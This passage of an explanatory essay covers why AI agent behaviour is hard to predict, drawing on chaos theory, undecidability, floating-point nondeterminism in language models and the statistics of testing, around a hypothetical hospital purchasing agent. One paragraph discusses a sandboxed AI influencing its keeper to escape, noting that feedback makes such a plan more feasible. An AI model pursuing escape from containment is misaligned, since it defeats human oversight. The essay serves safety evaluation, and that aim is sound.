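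The formula gives an estimate because *λ* is an average. In the example, a small error grows almost fourfold in a step that starts near 0 or 1, and nearly vanishes in a step that starts near 0.5. The formula also assumes that the simulation uses the right rule. If the true rule were 3.9999*x*(1 − *x*), the simulation would introduce a new small error at every step, and these errors would grow even if the starting value were perfect.

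### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger applied the same reasoning to a physical object in an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to show that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. His example is an idealised pinball machine with a flat, frictionless board, a ball that bounces perfectly, and three round disks in a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between two disks is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

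Heninger calculates how much an aiming error grows from one bounce to the next:

1. The ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance *b* = *R* sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle at which it meets the surface. An error d*b* in the path therefore causes an error d*θ* of at least d*b*/*R* in the angle.
2. The ball leaves at the same angle on the other side, so the intended and the actual path now differ in direction by 2d*θ*.
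3. The ball travels at least a distance *L* to the next disk, and by then the two paths are at least 2*L* × d*θ* apart.
4. The new error is therefore at least 2*L*/*R* times the old one, which makes it five times as large.

A launch error of 10^-10 metres, about the diameter of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it. An error of a tenth of a millimetre reaches that size by the fourth bounce. Making the launch a million times more precise therefore extends the prediction by only eight bounces.

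Heninger thinks that nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. This is too strict for an 80-gram pinball, whose quantum limit is closer to 10^-17 metres. But even that precision, which no real launcher could approach, would let us predict only about ten more bounces.

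### The horizon of the weather

In 1963, Lorenz thought the limit on weather forecasting could be anywhere from a few days to a few centuries. According to Heninger and Johnson, large weather simulations become less accurate than the historical average for the place and season after about 10 days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, measured how far ahead AI weather models can make skilful forecasts, defined as those whose departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with those of the real weather. A model they trained on about 40 years of records produced skilful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead for the pressure pattern a few kilometres above the ground.

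The atmosphere is harder to forecast than the formula suggests. In the formula, the horizon can be as long as we like if the initial error is small enough. But the atmosphere has motions of many sizes, and errors in the smallest ones grow fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in the large storms takes five days to ruin a forecast, that an error in systems half their size takes 2.5 days to reach the large storms, and that every further halving also halves the time. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... days, which never exceeds ten, however small the first error was. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this the "real" butterfly effect. (The name comes from a lecture in 1972, in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.)

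The usual estimate of the limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks, but researchers still dispute it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts of at least 33 days from starting states adjusted using an AI weather model. These were hindcasts, or forecasts for a period already over, so the adjustment could take account of the weather that followed. They show that some starting states allow skilful forecasts that far ahead, but a forecaster would have to find one before knowing the outcome.

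AI models may also be unreliable guides to this limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, and traced this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. To test the explanation, they used a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and trained 12 neural networks of the same design on data of varying completeness. The network with the least complete data was trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, and forecast them about seven times better than the network trained on the complete data. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about eight times smaller than the true one, because it had learned the average influence of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors.

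Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, showed the same pattern. The version that advances in 24-hour steps made skilful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, while the version that advances in one-hour steps did so only up to 2.0 days ahead.

Testers who build a more faithful replica might get worse forecasts from it. For example, a simulation that tracks every nurse and every box might forecast the hospital's weekly glove use less accurately than one that works with daily totals. But the simpler simulation may be worse at predicting rare events. AI weather models have trouble with unprecedented extremes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the models leave out small-scale motions.

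Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for a hospital and its suppliers. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes markets as likely to be chaotic to some extent, but notes that chaos is hard to prove in systems with so many parts. It also suggests that even the best possible copy of a human brain would stop matching the original within about a second, because networks of neurons can behave chaotically. This is a bold extrapolation, because the same neurons behave regularly in other circumstances and people are often quite predictable. A nurse who orders gloves every Monday will probably do so next Monday, even if her neurons behave chaotically. Without a measured exponent, the testers can estimate the horizon by running the replica from slightly different starting states and noting when the runs separate, although this gives only the replica's horizon, not the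 real system's.

### What undecidability adds

A forecaster with the exact starting state, the right equations and unlimited computing power could calculate the state of a chaotic system on any chosen day. In 1990 Cris Moore showed that even this forecaster cannot answer every question about the long run. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes the imaginary device he used as a kind of pinball machine. A player fires a ball into a box of bumpers, and the ball either leaves the box or bounces inside it forever.

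Moore arranged the bumpers so that the ball imitates a Turing machine. A Turing machine's tape is a row of symbols, which can be stored as the digits of a number. In the mathematical version, a point moves about on a square, and its two coordinates store the parts of the tape to the left and right of the reading head. When the head moves by one cell, a digit passes from one coordinate to the other. This stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other, and the stretching magnifies errors just as doubling the angle did in the earlier example. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) summarises Moore's result that the point reaches a certain region of the square if and only if the Turing machine halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it halts. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) discusses the physicist Charles Bennett's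 comment that undecidability is a more extreme kind of unpredictability than chaos, because it remains when the starting conditions are known exactly.

Mathematicians have since found the same property in other systems. In 2021, Eva Miranda and three colleagues constructed a fluid flow that carries a floating object to a certain place only if a given Turing machine halts. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that a ball bouncing between the walls of a flat table can also simulate any Turing machine.

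All these systems need infinite precision, which no real object has. If a player could choose a starting position across a one-metre-wide launcher to within the width of an atom, there would be about 10^10 positions, enough to store a tape of 33 binary symbols. A machine with such a short tape is finite, so its halting problem is decidable. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but have no implications for humans. Moore disagrees, and calls it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists do rely on theories with infinities, for example when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid.

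Moore makes a valid point about what scientists can derive from their theories, but the hospital's question is decidable because it covers only 90 days. Over that period, errors in the testers' starting data are a much bigger problem than undecidability.

### An attempt to join the two limits

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that chaos and undecidability together prevent an AI agent from finding out how far ahead it can predict. This prediction horizon is the longest time for which the agent's predictions stay within a fixed error of the truth for every possible starting state. Ganguly's proposition is that the agent's reasoning system cannot compute the horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with a positive Lyapunov exponent. If that is right, testers have no general method for working out how long to trust a simulation.

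Ganguly presents the argument as a proof sketch, and it has several gaps. A proof based on the halting problem has to construct, for every Turing machine, an environment whose horizon would reveal whether the machine halts. Ganguly states that the horizon "relates to the halting problem" but constructs no such environment. Alfonseca and colleagues did something similar for harm with their program HaltHarm.

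The sketch also assumes that the prediction error is always at least *Cε* × e^(*λt*), where *C* is a constant. This cannot hold for all times in a bounded system, such as the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), where two values can never be more than 1 apart. Where the assumption holds, it works against the conclusion, because the error must exceed *δ* by the time (1/*λ*) ln(*δ*/(*Cε*)). An agent that can calculate the environment's behaviour could check successive times until it found the first failure, and this search would be certain to end, unlike the wait for a program that may never halt.

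The last step uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent reasoning system that can handle arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This does not imply that *R* cannot prove how large the errors of *P* are, which is a different statement. Many statements of the same logical form ("for all times, the error stays below *δ*") are easy to prove.

Some version of the proposition may still be true, perhaps for environments like Moore's. It would rule out a single method for calculating the horizon in all environments, but individual horizons could still be calculated, as the table above shows for one rule.

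### Statistics and bounds beyond the horizon

A forecaster who can no longer predict the state of a chaotic system may still know a lot about its long-run behavior. For the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), mathematicians know the long-run distribution exactly. From almost any starting value, a run spends a fraction (2/π) arcsin √*a* of its steps below *a*, so about 20% of the values lie above 0.9. As far as anyone can tell, this holds for both the run that starts at 0.3 and the run that starts at 0.3001, although the two have nothing in common after a dozen steps. Exceptions include the run that starts at exactly 0.75, which stays there forever.

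Weather forecasters make use of this by running an ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different states. If it rains in 30 of 100 simulations, they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The testers could likewise vary the hospital's patients and deliveries from run to run and count how often the agent runs out of antidote. The variations have to be realistic, because if the runs stay too close together, the forecast looks more certain than it is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise this concern about AI weather models that lack the butterfly effect.

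The statistics of a simulation can still be trustworthy after rounding errors have pushed every run off course. Motter and Campbell explain that near the intended starting point there is usually another one whose exact trajectory stays close to the computed one for a chosen length of time, a property called shadowing. The computed run is then almost the same as a genuine run of the model from a different starting point, so it can still serve as a sample of what the model does. By this reasoning, a simulated 90 days could show the testers a quarter that might have happened, but it wouldn't predict the next one. Shadowing only deals with errors of calculation, so it doesn't correct for a replica that differs from the real hospital, for example by having the wrong suppliers.

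Heninger and Johnson list two situations in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In the first, the statistics change chaotically over time. In the second, the system can settle into any of several patterns, depending on how it starts. Motter and Campbell's example is a pendulum that ends up rotating either clockwise or anticlockwise, with an infinitely intricate boundary between the two sets of starting points. Similarly, which of two suppliers a hospital ends up using regularly might depend on who answered the first email, and an average over both cases would describe neither.

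Bounds can be more dependable than statistics. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then 4*x*(1 − *x*) is too, so repeating the calculation never produces a value outside that range. Lorenz proved something similar for a whole class of equations for fluids. He assumed that whenever *Q*, a form of energy, is above a certain level, friction removes it faster than heating adds it. *Q* must then fall to that level and can never rise above it again, however chaotic the motion is. The busy beaver deciders relied on the same kind of argument. At the hospital, the bank's cap of €5,000 per payment, combined with a limit of 200 payments a day, would keep the agent's daily spending at or below €1 million.

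### Control without a long forecast

Heninger concluded that a pinball player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics replied that good players do keep the ball in play for a very long time. Heninger explains how in the same essay. Good players catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic, so they need to foresee only the next shot. His calculation therefore shows a limit for someone who launches the ball and then only watches, but not for someone who can keep intervening.

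The rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) shows that controlling a chaotic system can require very little foresight. Suppose we want to hold *x* at 0.75. Near this value, each step roughly doubles the distance from it and reverses its direction, so an uncorrected deviation of 0.001 grows past 0.1 in seven steps. But if someone measures *x* before every step, with an error of at most 0.0001, and corrects the deviation they see, at most 0.0001 remains. The next step can only double that, so they can keep *x* within about 0.0002 of the target indefinitely while forecasting just one step ahead. Physicists have developed this idea into a field called control of chaos, which uses the sensitivity that makes forecasting difficult, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

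A purchasing agent also works by feedback. If it reorders gloves whenever the stock falls below 300 boxes, it doesn't need a forecast of how many patients will come in week nine. The testers may then be able to predict that the stock will stay between 200 and 500 boxes, even though they cannot predict the date of any order. But they need to know that deliveries arrive soon enough and that demand cannot jump too far in the meantime.

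Control requires repeated observation and the ability to act in time. If the measurements in the example stopped, a deviation of 0.0002 would exceed 0.1 after nine steps. AI Impacts similarly notes that people can influence the weather somewhat by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. Some errors also can't be corrected. If the agent pays a fraudster, it may be impossible to recover the money by the time someone notices the next day.

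The same distinction applies to an AI system acting from inside a sandbox. AI Impacts discusses a story in which a confined AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in disaster. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, because nobody could calculate the later events in advance. But a system that can see the results of its actions and send further messages doesn't need to calculate them, because it can correct its course along the way, as the pinball player does. Chaos is therefore a much better defence against a system that can send only one message and learns nothing afterwards than against one in constant contact with the outside.

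Chaos rules out only one of the three kinds of prediction that testers might attempt, which is forecasting a single trajectory beyond the prediction horizon. If the hospital's surroundings are chaotic, no replica can produce the correct list of orders for all 90 days. Testers can still predict how often an event will happen if the statistics are stable, and they can still prove that an event will never happen if the proof rests on a limit no trajectory can cross. Even in non-chaotic surroundings, the predicted list of orders might go wrong quite early, because a language model can magnify small differences in its own text.

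## How quickly runs of a language model diverge

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates the next scores from the whole text so far. The purchasing agent writes its orders this way, so one different token can lead to a different order.

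Developers often let a random draw pick each token. If only two candidates are likely, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, two runs will choose different tokens 48% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, two runs from the same prompt often produce different text because the computer rounds its numbers.

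### From a rounding error to a different word

Language models commonly run in 16-bit number formats, which save memory and time. One of these formats, BF16, keeps only two or three significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078, the next number above 1 that BF16 can represent. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again.

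A graphics processor splits the model's long sums into parts that it can calculate at the same time. The split depends on the type of processor, the number of processors sharing the work, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores on another machine, or on the same machine when it is handling more requests.

A small change in a model's scores usually doesn't affect which token it picks, because the leading token is far more probable than any other. It can change the pick when two tokens nearly tie. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different hardware setting, the same model continuing the same text gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. One answer continued with "know" and the other with "have", and from there the model calculated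 its scores from two different texts.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the condition for such a flip in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Suppose the leading token's score is higher than a rival's by *g*, and a change of number format adds *e*₁ to the leader's score and *e*₂ to the rival's. The rival overtakes the leader if and only if *e*₂ − *e*₁ > *g*. They acknowledge that this is simple algebra, but it explains why a tiny rounding error can change the text at one token while a fairly large one is harmless at another. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), changing the format typically moved a score by about 0.026. Where two runs diverged, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties. In runs that stayed together, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9.

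### How long two runs stay together

Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping. The probability that two runs still agree after *n* tokens is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*n*/10,000). About 37% of pairs agree after 10,000 tokens, and under 1% after 50,000. If the purchasing agent writes 500 tokens for each order, including its reasoning, it reaches 50,000 tokens after 100 orders. The testers' exact list of orders would probably be out of date by the middle of the first day.

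The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real chance varies a great deal with the model, the text and the number format. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of hardware on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems. They tested 12 hardware settings, covering every combination of two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes, in each of three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers.

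| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decimal digits | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | about 7 |
| Accuracy on AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500 (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Length of answers on AIME'24 (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |

On MATH500, more than 90% of this model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Even so, its BF16 score on the 500 problems moved by only about a point. The 9-point spread on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three answers, because that test has only 30 problems.

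Du and colleagues changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, on the same processor. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. Outside the Qwen family of models, the median position of the first different token was between 34 and 50. Repeated runs within one format were identical, which rules out other sources of variation in this experiment. TinyLlama's answers to mathematics problems were limited to 256 tokens, and 59% of them diverged. If the chance of a flip were the same at every token, it would have to be at least 1 in 290 to produce that result. An assumption of 1 in 10,000 is therefore conservative for a hospital whose vendor switches formats between the test and the release.

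They also tried to prevent the flips by recalculating the scores in FP32 whenever the top two nearly tied. This raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recalculating at every token took about 2.5 times as long and reached only 60%, because it also changed the scores at tokens where the two formats had agreed. The repair stopped helping with batches of eight or more requests.

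### How far the comparison with chaos holds

A language model can turn a tiny difference into a large one, as the weather can. Two research groups have looked inside models to see whether the difference grows in the same way.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied a single step of the calculation in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A model first converts its prompt into lists of numbers. They nudged these numbers by minute amounts and recorded the internal state from which the model calculates its scores. The response fell into three regimes, depending on the size of the nudge:

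- a stable regime, in which rounding wipes out the nudge and the result stays exactly the same;
- a chaotic regime, in which rounding errors grow as they pass through the model's layers and the result jumps about erratically;
- a signal-dominated regime, in which the nudge is large enough for its own effect to outweigh the rounding errors.

Instability here is the change in a model's internal state divided by the change in its input. With very small nudges to the input, the median was zero for both models on both sets of prompts, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most nudges changed nothing, but a rare one made the state jump. The means are large because each jump is divided by a very small nudge. Over a whole series of nudges, the state never moved by more than about 0.015.

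A jump of that size can change which token wins when the top two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", adjusted the numbers that represent it until the top two tokens almost tied, and then tested a fine grid of further changes no larger than 10^-8 in either direction. Neighbouring points on the grid had different winning tokens about 16% of the time, whereas a single straight border across the grid would separate fewer than 1% of neighbours. Nobody can therefore predict the winner near a tie without repeating the calculation down to the last digit. But Islam and colleagues constructed this tie, so the 16% does not measure how often ordinary text comes near one. They also suggest that numerical instability explains why systems of several cooperating agents fail on 23% to 31% of tasks, but this is a conjecture because they ran no such systems.

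Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, compared pairs of runs token by token. They used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and greedy decoding, and gave each pair prompts whose internal numbers differed very slightly. In about 90% of pairs, the internal states stayed close together, and sometimes moved closer, as long as both runs produced the same tokens. The distance between the states then rose sharply when one token differed.

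This differs from the smooth exponential growth that defines a Lyapunov exponent. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly, and that the jumps between discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent for a whole run. They recommend instead counting the tokens before the runs first differ.

They also limited how far back the model could look. The runs never diverged when it could see only the latest token, but diverged almost at once when it could see a few. With a medium window the runs again stayed together, because the altered prompt dropped out of view before it had flipped a token. With a long window they diverged after a delay. An agent that keeps its full history in view keeps rereading any hidden difference, which can therefore survive long enough to flip a token.

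The pattern also affects how much extra precision helps. In a chaotic system, each extra decimal place adds the same few steps to the prediction horizon. If the difference between two runs of a language model does not build up between flips, a rounding error one tenth as large should flip roughly one tenth as many near ties, and the runs should stay together about ten times as long. The drop from over 90% to 2.2% in Yuan and colleagues' experiment is some evidence for this. Extra precision may therefore help much more with a language model than with a weather forecast, but only until a token flips. After that, the two runs continue from different texts, and extra precision does not make them match again.

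None of these four studies tested a model with more than 20 billion parameters, and Jaca and colleagues tracked whole runs of only one model. A larger model might give its top next token a higher probability and so have fewer near ties. But it may also write much longer texts, and Du and colleagues found that reasoning models diverged more often than ordinary models of the same size.

### Whether different text means different conduct

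Differences in the wording of an agent's emails don't matter to the hospital if the agent still orders the right gloves. Du and colleagues found that wording changed far more often than results when Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote computer programs. Its full text was the same in both number formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% of the problems the programs either passed the tests in both formats or failed in both.

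The choice of format mattered more in mathematics, where the same model solved 19 of 100 problems in one format but not the other. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the total scores were almost equal, at 27% and 28%, and did not reflect these changes.

An agent acts mainly by calling tools and entering details into them. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same call, so every difference came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the details entered. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly.

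Where runs used the most similar sequences of tools, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequences varied more. Variation in the details of the tool calls did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. It often was in these tasks, for example when an agent searched for "alice" instead of "Alice". Treating such variation as benign would be risky in purchasing, where the details include the quantity and the supplier's account number. An agent could use the same tool in two runs but order 100 boxes in one and 1,000 in the other.

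Small differences between runs have more time to grow in longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs for each configuration. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs an evaluator chose, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

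One of their agents solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If each attempt at each problem had independently had a 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. Its results were therefore much more consistent than independent chance would produce, since it solved some problems reliably and never solved others. Even so, it solved more than a third of the problems on some attempts and failed them on others.

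Newer models also have fairly stable overall scores, though their results on some individual tasks change between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rate across three complete reruns of a set of tool-using tasks had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 either passed all three runs or failed all three on 93% of tasks, while two other models did so on 78% to 79%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested car infotainment systems for *ARIA* (2026), 25 of 30 runs matched the most common outcome for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict, and no two completed runs of the same scenario contradicted each other.

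*SaaS-Bench* (2026), in which agents operate real business software, is the closest of these tests to the hospital's work. Results varied least on simple tasks in a single application and most on complex tasks across several, where an early difference could lead to a completely different outcome. But each task starts afresh, whereas each of the hospital agent's orders builds on the results of all the earlier ones. Even a good estimate of its success rate on single orders would therefore poorly predict stock levels after three months.

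### Making runs exactly repeatable

Some of this variation is avoidable. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why greedy runs differ and how to prevent it. The paper rejects the explanation many engineers had given, that the parallel cores of a graphics processor may finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time. On a graphics processor, the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and a language model generating text typically uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

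Runs diverge mainly because the batch size varies. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the group determines how the processor splits its sums. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers, but a customer can't see or control the other requests. The hospital's agent might pick a different supplier because more people were using the server that morning.

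Thinking Machines' remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This can slow the model down somewhat, because the processor can no longer split the work in the fastest way for every batch. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, reports a test with a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters. In 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt, the usual kernels produced 80 different texts, while the new ones produced the same text every time. The test covers only one prompt, but it shows that divergence also happens in a model more than ten times as large as those in the four numerical studies.

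Exact repetition still requires keeping everything else the same. Thinking Machines notes that a different processor or software version may change the result, and Du and colleagues' runs were identical within each number format but not between formats. If the agent uses random draws, the testers must also fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates the draws.

### Why an exact repeat is not a forecast

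Suppose the vendor meets all these conditions. The testers run the agent through the first week in the replica, reset everything and run it again, and it places exactly the same orders. In the real first week, a supplier writes on Tuesday that the catheters will arrive on Friday, whereas the simulated supplier had promised Thursday. The agent's computation is still deterministic, but its input has changed, so it may place a different order, and every later order depends on what happened to this one.

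In Jaca and colleagues' experiment, the runs diverged after a change to the prompt far smaller than replacing a word, even though all of them used greedy decoding.

A run is repeatable if the same inputs always give the same outputs, but predicting it also requires knowing the inputs in advance. Deterministic inference removes the agent's own randomness from the forecast but leaves all the uncertainty about the hospital, which may be larger.

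Repeatability is more useful for investigating what has already happened. If the agent pays a forged invoice on day 40 and the hospital has recorded everything the agent received, engineers can replay the exact steps that led to the payment and look for the one that went wrong. If they then rerun the agent with one sentence of the invoice changed and it refuses to pay, the change must be the reason, because nothing else differed. With ordinary inference, the agent might have refused by chance even if the invoice had stayed the same.

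However, perfect repeatability can mislead testers who want to know how often the agent fails, because a thousand identical runs contain no more information than one. Even if the agent handles an email safely every time, it might pay the forged invoice when the email has one extra line. To find such failures, testers have to vary the inputs, as weather forecasters do with an ensemble, and then work out how much they can infer from the number of clean runs.

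## How much assurance a finite number of test runs gives

Suppose the testers vary the patients, prices and emails at random and run the purchasing agent through 1,000 simulated quarters, and it never pays a forged invoice. Its observed failure rate is zero, but an agent that pays a forged invoice in one of every 5,000 quarters on average would have an 82% chance of producing the same result.

### The rule of three

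Let *p* be the probability that a run contains a failure, and assume that it is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. A single run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean series less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

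Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3% per run. If 10,000 hospitals then use the agent for one quarter each, the test results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30 of them paying a forged invoice. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. At 18,000 orders per run and 500 tokens per order, the agent would have to write 27 trillion tokens.

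The 5% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound has less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that this particular agent is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad agents vendors submit for testing. Reducing the 5% to 1% raises the bound from 3/*n* to 4.6/*n*. A single failure in *n* runs raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

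Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. A system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight runs for about 10^10 hours between failures. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

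Developers also fix bugs as they find them, but the search slows down because frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

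A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. The same applies if the vendor updates the hospital's agent in week six.

Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to meet the same requirement in just 16 days. The hospital's testers can also run many copies of the agent at once, faster than real time. But they have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. A program can easily detect a payment to an unknown account, but judging whether an order for catheters was sensible may require a person.

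Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the tester believed beforehand. For a tester who starts with no opinion at all, the probability that a system survives a further time *t* after running for a time *t*₀ without failure is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 90 clean days, this tester should give the agent a 50% chance of another 90 clean days and a 10% chance of another 810. The exact figures depend on how we represent having no opinion, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

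Very reliable software can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The operators knew this because they had many switches in service, and nobody could have established it by testing beforehand.

### What other evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, but to justify a claim of a very low failure rate, they would have to know a great deal. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without a failure that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that before testing starts.

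The vendor's record might support such a belief. If all *n* of its earlier products met the requirement, and we know nothing else, the next one will meet it with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90%, which is far from near-certainty. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

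The hospital could have a second model check every invoice. If each model misses one forgery in 1,000 and they fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. However, in experiments, using separately written versions of the same program improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. A skilful forgery would probably be difficult for both models.

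Proofs can add more assurance, because they can rule out a type of failure without testing. For example, designers can prove that a system produces a certain output only if two of its modules agree. The bank's cap on payments works similarly, but the testers need evidence that the bank's real software matches the description in the proof.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, although the agent may have come much closer to failure in some than in others. For example, an agent might reject one forged invoice every time but accept another once in 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences to predict failures that have not yet occurred. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's reply to it shows a given behaviour. Testers can estimate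 this by sampling many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is giving one specific reply, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token in that reply.

The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each what fraction of queries would score higher.
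4. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that fraction to the score.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/*n*, which gives the score to expect from the worst of *n* queries.

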